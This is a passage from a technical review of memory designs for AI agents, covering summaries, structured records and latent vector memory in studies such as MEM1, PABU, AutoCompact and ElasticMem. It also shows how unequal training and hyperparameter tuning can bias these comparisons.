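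Most of the ColBench gap also appeared during training. Before training, the full-history agent passed 28.3% of tests and the summarising agent passed 26.4%. The gap then grew from 1.9 to 6.4 points, which looks like a loss in learning rather than a loss from the format itself. But Lidayan and colleagues noticed that the untrained summarising agent asked more questions before submitting its code. This useful habit may have hidden part of a loss that was there from the start.

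### MEM1 and the untrained baseline

Training matters just as much for the baseline. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer a list of questions by searching a database. At each turn, the agent writes an "internal state" that combines its memory with its reasoning, and drops older turns from the context. On lists of 16 questions, it scored 3.5 times as high as a model twice its size and needed 3.7 times less memory, but the larger model had not been trained on the task.

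Lidayan and colleagues later ran the same task with a trained full-history agent. The table shows the average number of correct answers for agents built on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Agent | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions | Peak tokens at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, untrained | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 1,540 |
| Full history, trained | 0.80 | 2.69 | 3.63 | 9,613 |
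| MEM1, retrained | 0.75 | 1.80 | 2.47 | 1,086 |
| ABBEL | 0.73 | 2.34 | 3.44 | 1,039 |
| ABBEL with a penalty for long belief states | 0.67 | 2.13 | 3.45 | 729 |

On 16 questions, MEM1 did six times as well as the untrained full-history agent but 32% worse than the trained full-history agent. Comparing MEM1 only with the untrained agent would make this loss look like a large gain.

Lidayan and colleagues describe ABBEL as on par with full history here, which holds at 16 questions, where the 5% gap is within measurement error. At eight questions, ABBEL answered 13% fewer correctly, or 21% fewer with the length penalty, and both gaps are probably too large to be due to chance.

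Results on the longest lists may also overstate how well the summaries perform. All the trained agents practised on lists of two questions, for which the full history peaked at 1,890 tokens. With 16 questions, that peak was five times as high, while ABBEL's grew by only half. Zhou and colleagues argue for discarding history because models reason less well over texts longer than those in their training. Training the full-history agent on longer lists might therefore restore its lead over the summaries.

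The belief states were readable but sometimes wrong. One question was whether the building at 200 West Street is taller than the one at 888 7th Avenue. ABBEL's belief state listed the building at "110 West 7th Street" as the taller one. A person comparing the belief state with the question would see the wrong address immediately.

### Summaries in coding agents

Coding agents produce much longer histories, and developers already use summaries to keep the agents working. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, to do this. When the context reaches a set length, the model summarises it and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries, so training also reinforces summaries that led to working code.

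Cassano and Rush compared the trained summaries with summaries produced by a carefully written prompt thousands of tokens long. The trained summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, against more than 5,000 for the prompted ones, and halved what they call the "error from compaction". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) repeats the finding without a figure. Lidayan and colleagues cite the work as evidence that summaries do worse than full history, but it doesn't include the size of the error with prompted summaries, so the remaining half could be a serious loss or a trivial one.

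Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoCompact* that an agent can also do better with summaries than with the full history. Their agent decides when to summarise, for example after locating a bug and before starting on the fix. They trained it first on 1,052 recorded runs in which a stronger model had corrected its summaries and the decisions around them, and then with reinforcement learning. The agent solved 39.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The same base model with its full history solved 30.4%, although the history always fitted in the context.

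But the baseline had none of this training, which is the same problem as with MEM1. Of the 9.2-point gain, 7.4 points came with the reinforcement learning, which also trains the agent to write code. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the trained model again and ignored its requests to summarise. It solved fewer issues, so the summaries contributed, especially when the budget per issue was small. An agent stops when its budget runs out, so a shorter context lets it take more steps.

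This control is better than most, since it compares a model with itself. It still favours summaries somewhat, because the model had learned to rely on them. The main results don't include an agent trained with the same reinforcement learning but given its full history.

Two of the other methods in the study left the model's weights unchanged. The agent solved 28.8% of issues when it summarised whenever the context reached 16,000 tokens, and 31.7% when it was given written criteria for when to summarise. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed limit can interrupt an investigation while the agent still needs the details. That is plausible, but differences of one or two points from 30.4% could easily be due to chance on 500 issues.

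### Selective memory in PABU

Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, report a larger gain from keeping less of the history. Their agent keeps the user's request, a short description of the current stage of the task, the actions it has already tried at that stage, the actions available, and any earlier observations it has chosen to save. On eight sets of tasks, it succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 65.4% and 60.8% for two agents that kept the full history and were trained on the same recordings.

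Those agents trained on the same recordings but in different ways. For PABU, a language model marked which actions in each recording had mattered, and Jiang and colleagues replaced each of the others with the next useful action. They separated the effects using a smaller model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks.

| Memory | Training actions | Success | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
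| Full history | Original | 48.5% | 1,672,162 | 22,219 |
| Full history | Useful ones only | 80.5% | 1,389,159 | 18,495 |
| Full history | Others replaced | 84.5% | 1,015,571 | 15,042 |
| PABU | Others replaced | 90.0% | 502,426 | 25,869 |

Training on better actions raised success by 36 points, and changing the memory added another 5.5. The scores appear to come from 200 test tasks, which would give a rough 95% interval of −1 to 12 points for the effect of memory, so the change may have had no effect. The 5.5 points also may not come from memory alone, because PABU also learned to predict the stage of the task. The reduction in input is much clearer, at about half, though PABU wrote 72% more output.

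PABU also did worse on some tasks. It succeeded on 35% of weather queries, compared with 60% for the better full-history agent, and on 75% of film queries, compared with 90%.

### When shortening the history helps

The next table lists the comparisons in which both agents used the same model and had the same or nearly the same training. The row for model-written summaries on household and science tasks combines ten groups of tasks from Chittepu and colleagues, weighting each group by its number of test instances.

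| Task and shorter memory | Source | Change in performance | Reduction in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination Lock, summaries | Lidayan and colleagues | 11% more wrong guesses | 49% |
| ColBench, summaries | Lidayan and colleagues | 12% fewer tests passed | 70% |
| 8 questions, summaries | Lidayan and colleagues | 13% fewer correct answers | 86% |
| 16 questions, summaries | Lidayan and colleagues | 5% fewer correct answers | 89% |
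| Household and science tasks, model-written summaries | Chittepu and colleagues | 10% fewer successes | 9–55% |
| Household and science tasks, record kept by a program | Chittepu and colleagues | 2% more successes | up to 71% |
| ALFWorld, PABU | Jiang and colleagues | 7% more successes | 51% |
| Software issues, summaries at a fixed length | Zhang and colleagues | 5% fewer solved | capped at 16,000 tokens |

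Free-form summaries lowered performance by between 5% and 13% in these comparisons, while the two gains came from memories with a fixed structure. Neither gain is statistically secure, but Chittepu and colleagues tested two memories with the same recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which makes the difference between them informative. The model succeeded on about 73% of tasks with model-written summaries, 80% with the full history and 82% with the program's record. Keeping only the last few steps, in slightly less text than the summaries used, gave 72%, so the summaries were barely better than discarding everything older.

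A structured record works well when a task depends on a short list of facts that a person or a search algorithm can identify in advance. In many household tasks, these facts are the places already searched, the object in hand and the current stage. For two groups of tasks, one of which involved finding and placing two objects, the search found no such list and instead produced a plain log of the last 40 steps, which saved little or nothing.

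The savings grow with the length of the task. In a navigation task of up to 576 steps, the full history reached 27,500 tokens per call, while the program's record stayed near 250. Chittepu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in success (*p* = 0.18), though with 50 test episodes they could have missed a moderate one. On tasks this long, much of the history is also out of date. Zhang and colleagues argue that failed attempts and old test output distract a coding agent. If so, removing them could improve performance as well as save money. In Wordle, which lasts at most six guesses, there is little to save and every old clue is still relevant.

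## Written memory compared with memory held as vectors

Language models receive summaries, program records and full histories as text, but latent memory as vectors. *ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent memory system that correctly answered twice as many questions about long conversations as the best text system. Most of that lead disappears when a text-based model gets similar training. When both kinds of memory have the same budget, which one does better depends on the question.

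### How vectors enter a language model

A language model doesn't process words directly. Its embedding layer first turns each token into a vector, so the rest of the model works on a list of vectors. A *soft token* is an extra vector inserted into that list. It has the same length as a word's vector but need not match any word. If E is the embedding layer, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are text tokens and *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are soft tokens, the model's input is

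[E(*x*₁), …, E(*x*ₙ), *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ]

In principle, a soft token can carry far more information than a word. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 conveys roughly 17 bits. A soft token for Qwen3-8B, a common open model, consists of 4,096 numbers, which is over 16,000 bits even at 4 bits per number. Writing also forces the model to choose specific words. If it is unsure whether a speaker was annoyed or disappointed, it has to pick one or use extra words to express the doubt, whereas a vector can lie between the two. Vectors are also easier to train, because training can adjust a vector slightly but can only replace a word with another word.

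None of this guarantees that a model can use the extra capacity.

### How ElasticMem works

ElasticMem varies the number of soft tokens it spends on each memory:

1. A frozen copy of the language model reads each chunk of past text once. ElasticMem stores the last internal vector as a search key and the last 20 as the chunk's content.
2. When a question arrives, the model reads it and generates one extra token. The model's internal vector at that token becomes the search query.
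3. ElasticMem retrieves the chunks whose keys have the highest cosine similarity to the query.
4. A small network compares the retrieved chunks and gives each one between 0 and 20 soft tokens. A chunk that gets 0 has no further effect.
5. Another small network, the projector, translates the chosen vectors into the form the model expects as input.
6. The model receives the question, the soft tokens and any answer options, and produces its answer.

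During training, the system attempts each question four times and reinforces the choices behind the attempts that scored above the group's average. Training adjusts both small networks and the weights that LoRA adds to the language model, whose original weights stay fixed.

ElasticMem is partly interpretable because it keeps the original text of each chunk next to the vectors. A person can see which passages it retrieved and how many soft tokens each one got. For example, when the task was to heat an apple and put it on a countertop, ElasticMem gave many tokens to advice about cooling an object and placing it on a shelf. That seems sensible, since a shelf and a countertop are both open surfaces. But the vectors are unreadable, and Feng and colleagues note that such examples don't establish that any one memory caused a success.

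### The headline comparison

Feng and colleagues compared ElasticMem with seven text-memory systems and three other latent-memory systems. One test, LoCoMo, consists of ten-option multiple-choice questions about long conversations. Another, ALFWorld, is the set of household tasks. In ALFWorld, the memory holds lessons from earlier tasks, and ElasticMem's agent sees the last five steps of the current task as ordinary text. The ALFWorld scores therefore mostly measure how well the agent reuses experience rather than how well it tracks the current task.

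The table gives results with Qwen2.5-7B, an old and fairly small model. It includes all the latent systems and the three text systems that ranked first or tied for first in their group on either test.

| System | Memory | LoCoMo: correct answers | LoCoMo: tokens per question | ALFWorld: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Text | 42% | 3,289 | 7% |
| MemoryOS | Text | 42% | 4,998 | 39% |
| Mem0 | Text | 38% | 921 | 41.6% |
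| AutoCompressor | Latent | 55% | 234 | 22% |
| M+ | Latent | 62% | 154 | 30% |
| MemGen | Latent | 68% | 198 | 36% |
| ElasticMem | Latent | 84% | 362 | 52.9% |

Taken at face value, the results imply that keeping memory as text lowers the score by 42 points on LoCoMo, half of ElasticMem's score, and by 11 points on ALFWorld, about a fifth of its score.

On ALFWorld, three of the four latent systems scored below both Mem0 and MemoryOS, so holding memory as vectors does not by itself ensure a higher score.

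### Unequal training and source material

Feng and colleagues retrained every latent system on each task's training examples. Their appendix gives the prompts that the text systems use to build memories and answer questions, but it lists no task training for the text systems, so those systems presumably ran on the language model as released.

A model trained on LoCoMo's 885 training questions learns how to use a memory, but it also sees what the questions look like and how the right answer tends to differ from the nine wrong ones. One test question asks whether Evan would prefer walking tours in cities or a camping trip in the outdoors, and only one of the ten options repeats either phrase. A text system called MemP retrieved nothing for this question and still answered it correctly. The study does not include a model with the same training but no memory, so it is unclear how much of ElasticMem's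 84% depends on its memory, and the normalised cost can't be calculated.

Training on LoCoMo itself can't explain ElasticMem's whole lead over the text systems. A version trained only on ALFWorld scored 62% on LoCoMo, and one trained on a different set of conversation questions scored 73%, both well above the best text system's 42%. But these versions had still been trained to use their memory on some task, while the text systems apparently had no such training.

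On ALFWorld, the two groups also received different source material. The latent systems got 2,832 "skill cards", in which Google's Gemini had summarised successful attempts as reusable advice, with steps to follow and the usual locations of objects. The text systems got the raw records of the same attempts and had to extract their own memories. Several of these systems were designed to collect facts about a user, which affected what they stored. In one example, LangMem's memory contained lines such as "There is a keychain 1 on sidetable 1", which is no use in a different house. The skill cards are plain text, so a text system could have read them unchanged.

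### Giving the text model the same training

Feng and colleagues ran a second comparison that removes much of this imbalance. The five models in this comparison have the same training examples, source information, number of retrieved chunks and number of training updates. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains a model to reproduce correct answers, and GRPO is the group-based reinforcement learning described above.

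| Model | Training | LoCoMo | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text memory | SFT | 59.9% | 38.0% |
| Text memory | GRPO | 65.0% | 42.0% |
| Text memory, more trainable weights | GRPO | 68.2% | 44.9% |
| ElasticMem without its projector | GRPO | 73.9% | 46.0% |
| ElasticMem | GRPO | 84.1% | 52.9% |

The strongest text model closes 62% of the original gap between the best text system and ElasticMem on LoCoMo, gaining 26.2 of 42.1 points. On ALFWorld it closes 29% of the gap, gaining 3.3 of 11.3 points.

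These percentages are only a rough guide to how much of the gap came from training, because the trained text model is not a trained version of A-MEM or Mem0. Even with SFT, the text model did worse on ALFWorld than Mem0 did with no apparent training. Training a better text design in the same way might narrow the remaining gap.

The remaining gap is 15.9 points on LoCoMo and 8.0 on ALFWorld. It can't be attributed to the use of text alone, because the two models differ in how they search and how they divide space between memories, as well as in whether the memories arrive as words or vectors. Feng and colleagues write that the comparisons "do not isolate elastic allocation from all other interface differences". The number of trainable weights may also differ, since exact matching "is not established", and equal numbers of updates don't mean equal computation.

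In the row without the projector, the stored vectors go straight into the model, and this version beats the strongest text model by 5.7 points on LoCoMo and 1.1 on ALFWorld. The projector, a trained translation step, adds the other 10.2 and 6.9 points, which make up most of the remaining lead. Text needs no such step because a language model can already read it, but a text model could have used the same extra weights for something else.

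The 8.0-point ALFWorld gap is also fairly uncertain, because with 274 test episodes its rough 95% interval runs from about 0 to 16 points. The LoCoMo gap is too large to be due to chance in which questions were tested, though all 314 questions come from just two conversations.

### Equal memory budgets

ElasticMem and the text memories it was compared with also used very different amounts of context. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) compares text and latent memory with the context budget held fixed. The researchers used the same 4-billion-parameter model for both memories and trained it to answer questions from each. The text memory was a summary of a document. For the latent memory, they added a set number of trainable tokens to the end of the document, ran the model over everything, and kept only the internal computations at the added tokens. These computations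 enter the model at every layer, whereas ElasticMem's soft tokens enter only at the input.

They split the questions in two ways. A question is *verbatim* if its answer appears word for word in the document. It is *single-evidence* if one passage answers it, and *multi-evidence* if the model has to combine several. At equal budgets, text had a larger advantage over latent memory on verbatim and single-evidence questions. Latent memory was more competitive when the model had to infer the answer or combine evidence.

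This nearly reverses the usual argument for latent memory, which Hu and colleagues also make, that vectors preserve fine detail that summaries drop. A summary of text can copy a name or a date exactly. Vectors have a clearer advantage when words describe the source badly, as with the winding path that the robots in RoboMME had to copy.

Even this comparison slightly favours latent memory. Training on the answers adjusted how the model wrote its latent memory, but with text the model apparently learned only to read its summaries, not to write better ones. Text's advantage on exact facts may therefore be larger than it looks.

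Lee and colleagues also tried both memories together, with 8,000 tokens of text and 128 latent slots. Text alone answered 25.9% of questions correctly, and their figures imply about 18% for latent memory alone. Picking the correct answer whenever either memory produced one would have scored 32.0%, so each memory lets the model answer some questions that it can't answer with the other. But a model trained on both scored 24.1%. Swapping in latent vectors from an unrelated document didn't hurt its score, so it had learned to ignore the latent memory. Extra training that forced it to use the latent memory for non-verbatim questions raised accuracy to 28.6%.

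This suggests that a designer who wants readable memory could compromise by keeping the notes and adding a small latent memory beside them. The combination gained 2.7 points over text alone here, but the notes are then an incomplete record of what the agent remembers.

Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues (2026), in *MEMORILLA*, found a similar split between types of question. Their system condenses a whole collection of documents into 16 soft tokens. They trained it on data from all eight of their benchmarks but ran the text systems on frozen models, so its higher average score has the same problem as ElasticMem's headline result. The pattern within a benchmark is more informative, since training should help with every type of question. On questions about books and film scripts, Memorilla scored higher than a system that retrieves up to 50 passages, by 4.9 points on "why" questions and 7.0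 on "how" questions, but scored 3.5 points lower on "who" questions and 2.9 lower on "which" questions. Training could still explain part of this pattern, because the scores measure word overlap with a reference answer and training may help most with the phrasing of longer answers.

On PubMedQA, Memorilla scored 59% and a text-compression method scored 69%, even though the unequal training favoured Memorilla. The relevant documents total only 324 tokens, and there is little reason to turn such a short source into vectors.

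Fallahpour and colleagues also tested an agent in a text game, but it had the full text history as well as the latent memory, so the experiment can't show which of the two is better.

### Detail that a model stores but can't use

*NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared text with vectors made from the same passages. The NextMem method turns each passage into 15 vectors and can decode them back into text. A model then answers questions from the original text, the vectors, or the decoded text. The table also includes ICAE, an older method that uses 128 vectors.

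| Questions | Original text | NextMem vectors | NextMem, decoded to text | ICAE vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 93.5% | 51.8% | 80.7% | 85.7% |
| SQuAD | 93.4% | 32.2% | 75.7% | 77.8% |
| LoCoMo | 69.9% | 28.7% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LongMemEval | 69.7% | 19.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |

The original text scored higher every time, partly because NextMem had only 15 vectors for each 128-token chunk. ICAE had about one vector per token and still scored 8 to 20 points lower than the text, though its published version may run on a different language model.

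The difference between NextMem's two columns is more interesting. Decoding nearly doubled the score on LoCoMo, even though it can't add information about the passage. The vectors already contained the facts, but the model couldn't use them in that form. A large capacity is therefore a weak argument for latent memory unless training also teaches the model to read it. The importance of ElasticMem's projector is consistent with this.

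People can't normally read latent memory, but NextMem is a partial exception because a person could decode its vectors into text and check what they contain. On LoCoMo, the decoded passages scored 0.96 out of 1 against the originals on F1, a measure of word overlap. But answers based on the decoded text were still 16 points less accurate than answers based on the originals. This may be because F1 treats all words alike, while a question often depends on a single name or number. An error in one of those details could also mislead someone inspecting the decoded memory.

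### A latent belief state

The systems described so far mostly answer questions about documents. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses vectors as a belief state that the agent updates at every step of a task. Four soft tokens hold the evidence gathered so far, and eight more each represent a different hypothesis about what the agent can't see. After each action, LAMB checks how well each hypothesis predicted the result and uses this to update the hypotheses and their weights.

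The design is meant to keep the memory from assigning probability to impossible situations. Suppose a mug is either in the cabinet or in the sink, with equal odds. A memory that stores the two probabilities separately has 50% for each, which implies a 25% chance that the mug is in both places and a 25% chance that it is in neither. Storing two complete hypotheses, each with half the weight, rules out both of these cases. Ding and colleagues argue that text handles this badly because it has to repeat the shared evidence for every alternative. That doesn't seem true in general, since "the mug is in the cabinet or the sink" is a short sentence. It is more plausible when there are many linked possibilities.

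On 200 ALFWorld tasks, LAMB succeeded within 30 actions 92.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% for PABU, the selective text memory from Jiang and colleagues. But LAMB's training included facts taken directly from the simulator, such as the true locations of objects. Without that supervision, LAMB also scored 86.5%. In this comparison, the closest to like-for-like in the study, the two formats performed equally well.

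Two other versions of LAMB show that the agent's success depends heavily on how its memory is designed. With no memory in its input, the agent still succeeded 80.0% of the time, so memory added at most 12.5 percentage points. With a latent memory of 12 soft tokens that were not separated into evidence and hypotheses, it succeeded only 46.5% of the time, far less often than with no memory.

Ding and colleagues also tested what each memory retained when the agents replayed identical sequences of actions. Eight steps after the agent had looked at a location, a reader had to pick out the original observation from four candidates. The reader succeeded every time with LAMB's vectors and with the full history, which is also text, but only 33% of the time with PABU's text, against 25% for guessing. PABU did worse because it had dropped the observation. The replayed actions never mentioned the location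 again, so dropping it may have done no harm here.

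## Unequal hyperparameter tuning

An agent's score depends on its hyperparameters as well as its memory. Researchers usually train an agent under many hyperparameter settings and keep the best combination, so a wider search gives the agent more chances to score well. For the survival game Avalon, Paischer and colleagues listed 27 combinations for Semantic HELM, the agent that stores its memory as words, and only 4 for the memoryless agent. A difference that large can hide a loss in performance caused by the readable memory, or make the memory look beneficial.

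### The best of many settings

Suppose two agents are equally good, and each one's score under a randomly chosen combination follows the same normal distribution. Let F(*v*) be the probability that a single score is at most *v*. The best of *n* independent scores is at most *v* only if all of them are, so, as *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) sets out,

P(best ≤ *v*) = F(*v*)ⁿ

A normally distributed score is less than one standard deviation above its mean 84.1% of the time. With 4 combinations, the chance that none scores above that level is 0.841⁴, or 50%. With 27, it is about 1%.

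The formula also gives the expected best score, which is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for 4 combinations and 2.00 for 27. An agent tuned over 27 combinations would therefore lead an equally good agent tuned over 4 by about one standard deviation on average, or about 5 points if the standard deviation across combinations is 5 points.

Extra trials add less once the search is large. The expected best of 108 combinations is 2.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 240 is 2.81. More than doubling the search therefore adds only about 0.3 standard deviations.

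### Correlated settings and real differences

Scores on a grid are correlated because neighbouring combinations tend to perform similarly. If every pair of scores has correlation *r*, the expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). A correlation of 0.5 reduces the lead from 0.97 standard deviations to 0.69.

The reduction can be much larger if most of the hyperparameters have little effect on the score. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* that one or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation on each task, though which ones varied by task. Semantic HELM's grid on Avalon has 27 combinations, from three values for each of three hyperparameters. If only the learning rate affected the score, with no random variation, the grid would produce three distinct scores. The expected best of three is 0.85 standard deviations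 above the mean, slightly less than the expected best of the memoryless agent's four learning rates.

How much of the lead remains after retraining depends on why the scores differ. If the differences are pure luck, the winning combination's lead disappears when researchers retrain it with new seeds. If some combinations really are better, the lead persists, but it comes from the search, not from the agent's memory. With normally distributed scores, the share of the lead that remains after retraining equals the share of the variance that comes from real differences. If that share is half, a 5-point lead shrinks to 2.5 points.

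Hyperparameter settings often make a real difference to scores in reinforcement learning. In 119 of the 126 cases that Eimer and colleagues examined, the worst value of a hyperparameter scored more than one standard deviation below the best. *SoK* (2026) reports drastic differences on a simulated network-defence task after changing a single setting. Twenty agents were trained per version, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

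### Semantic HELM's search grids

The appendix to Semantic HELM lists the values that Paischer and colleagues searched. The LSTM row gives the grid they used for the recurrent baseline in their 2022 HELM study. This assumes that they reused that grid, because they report only that they tuned the same hyperparameters by the same scheme.

| Tasks | Agent | Values searched | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
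| MiniGrid and MiniWorld | Semantic HELM | 4 learning rates, 4 entropy coefficients, 3 rollout lengths | 48 |
| MiniGrid and MiniWorld | LSTM | 3 learning rates, 4 entropy coefficients, 3 batch sizes, 3 network widths | 108 |
| Avalon | Semantic HELM | 3 learning rates, 3 numbers of words per image, 3 intervals between stored images | 27 |
| Avalon | Memoryless | 4 learning rates | 4 |
| Avalon | Dreamerv2 | published settings | 1 |
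| Psychlab | Semantic HELM | 4 learning rates | 4 |

The entropy coefficient controls how strongly training encourages varied actions, and the rollout length is the number of steps the agent plays between updates.

Paischer and colleagues call the MiniGrid, MiniWorld and Psychlab searches grid searches, which normally means trying every combination. For Avalon they only list the values, so they may have tried fewer than all 27 combinations. At about 15 hours per run, the full grid would have taken about 17 days with one seed per combination, which is slow but feasible.

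On Avalon, Semantic HELM led the memoryless agent by only 0.009. If scores varied between hyperparameter combinations with a standard deviation of 0.01, trying 27 combinations for Semantic HELM and 4 for the memoryless agent would by itself produce a lead of about that size. Dreamerv2 used the settings from *Avalon* (2022), the paper that introduced the game. Semantic HELM scored 0.013 lower than Dreamerv2 despite its extra tuning, so the true gap may be wider.

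The search on Psychlab was much smaller, which makes Semantic HELM's best result more convincing. The appendix describes only the four learning rates there, and HELMv2 presumably got the same four, so a larger search is unlikely to explain Semantic HELM's lead over HELMv2. Unequal tuning is harder to rule out for the two Dreamer agents, because the appendix mentions no search for them on this task.

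On the MiniGrid corridor, the LSTM learned more slowly than Semantic HELM, even though its hyperparameter grid may have been more than twice as large. But the LSTM's highest learning rate in the 2022 grid was 0.0001, a fifth of Semantic HELM's highest. On two of six MiniGrid tasks, the original HELM did best at 0.0003, the top of its range in that search. A higher rate might have helped the LSTM too, so its slow learning could come partly from the range that Paischer and colleagues chose.

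### Baselines that improve with tuning

Paischer and colleagues' results show how much a baseline's score can change between studies. Their memoryless agent scored 21% higher on Avalon than the same design did in the original paper. They searched over four learning rates, including the one used in the original paper. If that rate performed best again, the improvement must have come from something else, such as luck or a change in the code.

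They also suspected that Dreamerv3 was poorly tuned for MiniWorld, where it did no better than the memoryless agent and clearly worse than the older Dreamerv2. Semantic HELM's readable memory would seem to improve performance on these tasks if the baseline is Dreamerv3, but to reduce it if the baseline is Dreamerv2.

Recurrent networks, the usual black-box baseline, have often been poorly implemented. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, noted that many papers had reported poor results for them on partially observable tasks. They built a carefully tuned version that did at least as well as specialised methods on 18 of the 21 tasks they compared, all of which those methods had been designed for.

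A single design choice could change the return substantially. On a simulated four-legged robot with hidden velocities, replacing one standard learning algorithm with another raised the return from 311 to 2,124. On a walking robot with hidden positions, training on sequences of 5 steps instead of 64 raised the return from 121 to 264. Ni and colleagues picked these examples because their effects were the largest, so most choices matter less. Their comparison also somewhat favours the recurrent agent, because they selected its best version on the same tasks used for the comparison and took some competitors' results from earlier publications.

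Recent work still has this problem. *RLBenchNet* (Smirnov and Gu, 2025) compared several black-box memories using mostly default settings, without extensive tuning. Its LSTM and GRU learned nothing useful on the MiniGrid corridor, while Mamba-2 came close to the maximum return. Paischer and colleagues' LSTM eventually solved the corridor, but *RLBenchNet* narrowed the agent's view from seven by seven tiles to three by three, so the settings may not fully explain the failure. Still, almost any readable memory would appear to involve no loss of performance when compared with an LSTM that had failed to learn.

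In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) give the largest demonstration that tuning can change a ranking. They trained ten algorithms on recorded data from 114 datasets, usually with about 200 policies per algorithm and dataset. Their tuned agents did substantially better than the original implementations run with recommended or closely matching settings, and one algorithm, IQL, overtook another, BCQ. Simple imitation of the recorded actions, which often ranks near the bottom of leaderboards, also became much more competitive. They did not compare interpretable memories, but tuning could easily change the ranking of a readable memory and an LSTM too.

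### Tuning that favours the black box

Researchers know their own design best and have a reason to keep tuning it until it performs well, which tends to make the performance lost by using a readable memory look too small. But a black-box baseline can benefit from years of earlier work. The default settings for an LSTM agent come from many earlier projects, whereas nobody had published good values for the number of words Semantic HELM should store per image.

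A new design may also have more settings to explore. Four trials can test four learning rates for a memoryless agent, but they would barely explore Semantic HELM's three hyperparameters on Avalon. Some of the difference between 27 and 4 trials is therefore reasonable. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) doubt that any simple rule can make such comparisons fair, because past experience with a popular model narrows the range its users need to search, and the effect of that experience is often impossible to measure.

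Reusing one agent's settings for another can reverse their ranking. Ni and colleagues trained agents that saw the full state with the settings they had chosen for their recurrent agent. The full-state agents often did worse than the recurrent agent, although they had all the information it had to infer. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the borrowed settings and expect that further tuning would put the full-state agents ahead. An interpretable agent that runs on settings chosen for an LSTM could do worse for the same reason, and its memory would then appear to reduce performance more than it does.

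### Prompts and memory configuration

Agents built on language models have other things to tune, such as the wording of prompts, the number of memories they retrieve and the point at which they summarise. Designers don't always count these as hyperparameters, but trying several versions and keeping the best has the same effect.

Semantic HELM, which uses a language model as part of its memory, is a documented case. Paischer and colleagues treat the number of words retrieved per image as a hyperparameter, along with the short phrases that help CLIP match words with images. On Avalon, CLIP tended to return abstract words such as "biome" and "screenshot". Adding those words to the phrases, as in "a biome containing a", made CLIP less likely to return them.

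The 27 combinations include the number of words but not the phrases. Paischer and colleagues chose the phrases by looking at the words they produced, and don't say how many versions they tried, so the total amount of tuning is unknown. But choosing phrases for sensible words rather than a high return is less likely to pick out lucky training runs.

For coding agents, configuration can decide whether summaries appear to help. AutoCompact's base model solved 1.6 percentage points fewer software issues when it summarised at a fixed length than when it kept the full history, and 1.3 points more when it was given written criteria, though both differences could be due to chance. If a designer tried ten equally good configurations, and luck moved each score independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would be expected to score about 3 points above the average. The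 full-history agent would not get this boost because it has no summary prompt to tune.

### Equal trials or equal computation

The simplest remedy is to give every agent the same number of tuning trials, as Tao and colleagues did for the standard agents on the T-Maze. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends stating the budget and gives an example sentence in which every algorithm gets 30 tuning runs across three scenarios and a final test on five new seeds.

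Agents tuned with the same number of trials can use very different amounts of computation. If a readable agent takes 15 hours per run and a black-box agent takes 5, then 27 trials of the first use as much computation as 81 of the second. Equal trials suit a comparison of the designs themselves, while equal computation is more useful to someone choosing between them on a fixed budget. If the budget is running time, Eimer and colleagues advise using comparable hardware for every agent.

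The search method also matters. Eimer and colleagues compared automated tuning with published settings from an 810-run search on three video games. One automated tool, using at most 64 runs, ranked slightly ahead of the published settings on average. The number of trials is therefore only a rough measure of how well someone has tuned an agent.

The search ranges need checking too, because if good trials cluster at the edge of a range, the best value may lie beyond it. Omi and colleagues compared how often values fell near an edge in their best 10% of trials and in all trials. They found almost no difference, so their ranges were probably wide enough. The same check on the LSTM's learning rates would show whether 0.0001 was too low a limit.

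Dodge and colleagues point out that when tuning budgets are unequal, a win by the agent with the smaller budget still holds, because giving it more trials would not change the result. If the agent with the larger budget wins, its lead could come from the design, the budget or both.

### Performance against search budget

Dodge and colleagues suggest reporting the expected best score for every budget up to the number of trials, instead of only the final winner. This needs no extra training if the trials used randomly chosen settings. Sort the *N* scores from lowest to highest as *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, with the last index equal to *N*. The expected best of *k* trials is then approximately

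Σᵢ *v*ᵢ × [(*i* ÷ *N*)ᵏ − ((*i* − 1) ÷ *N*)ᵏ]

The term in brackets is the probability that the *i*th score is the highest of *k* random draws. Suppose four trials of a readable agent score 40, 50, 60 and 90, and four trials of a black-box agent score 65, 70, 72 and 75.

| Trials per agent | Readable agent | Black-box agent | Raw cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 2.5 |
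| 3 | 75.9 | 73.4 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 79.8 | 73.9 | −5.9 |

The readable agent is worse for someone who can run only one or two trials and better for someone who can run more. Reporting only the best scores, 90 and 75, would hide this. The formula gives 79.8 instead of 90 for four trials because it allows the same score to be drawn more than once, so it underestimates the best score when *k* is close to *N*.

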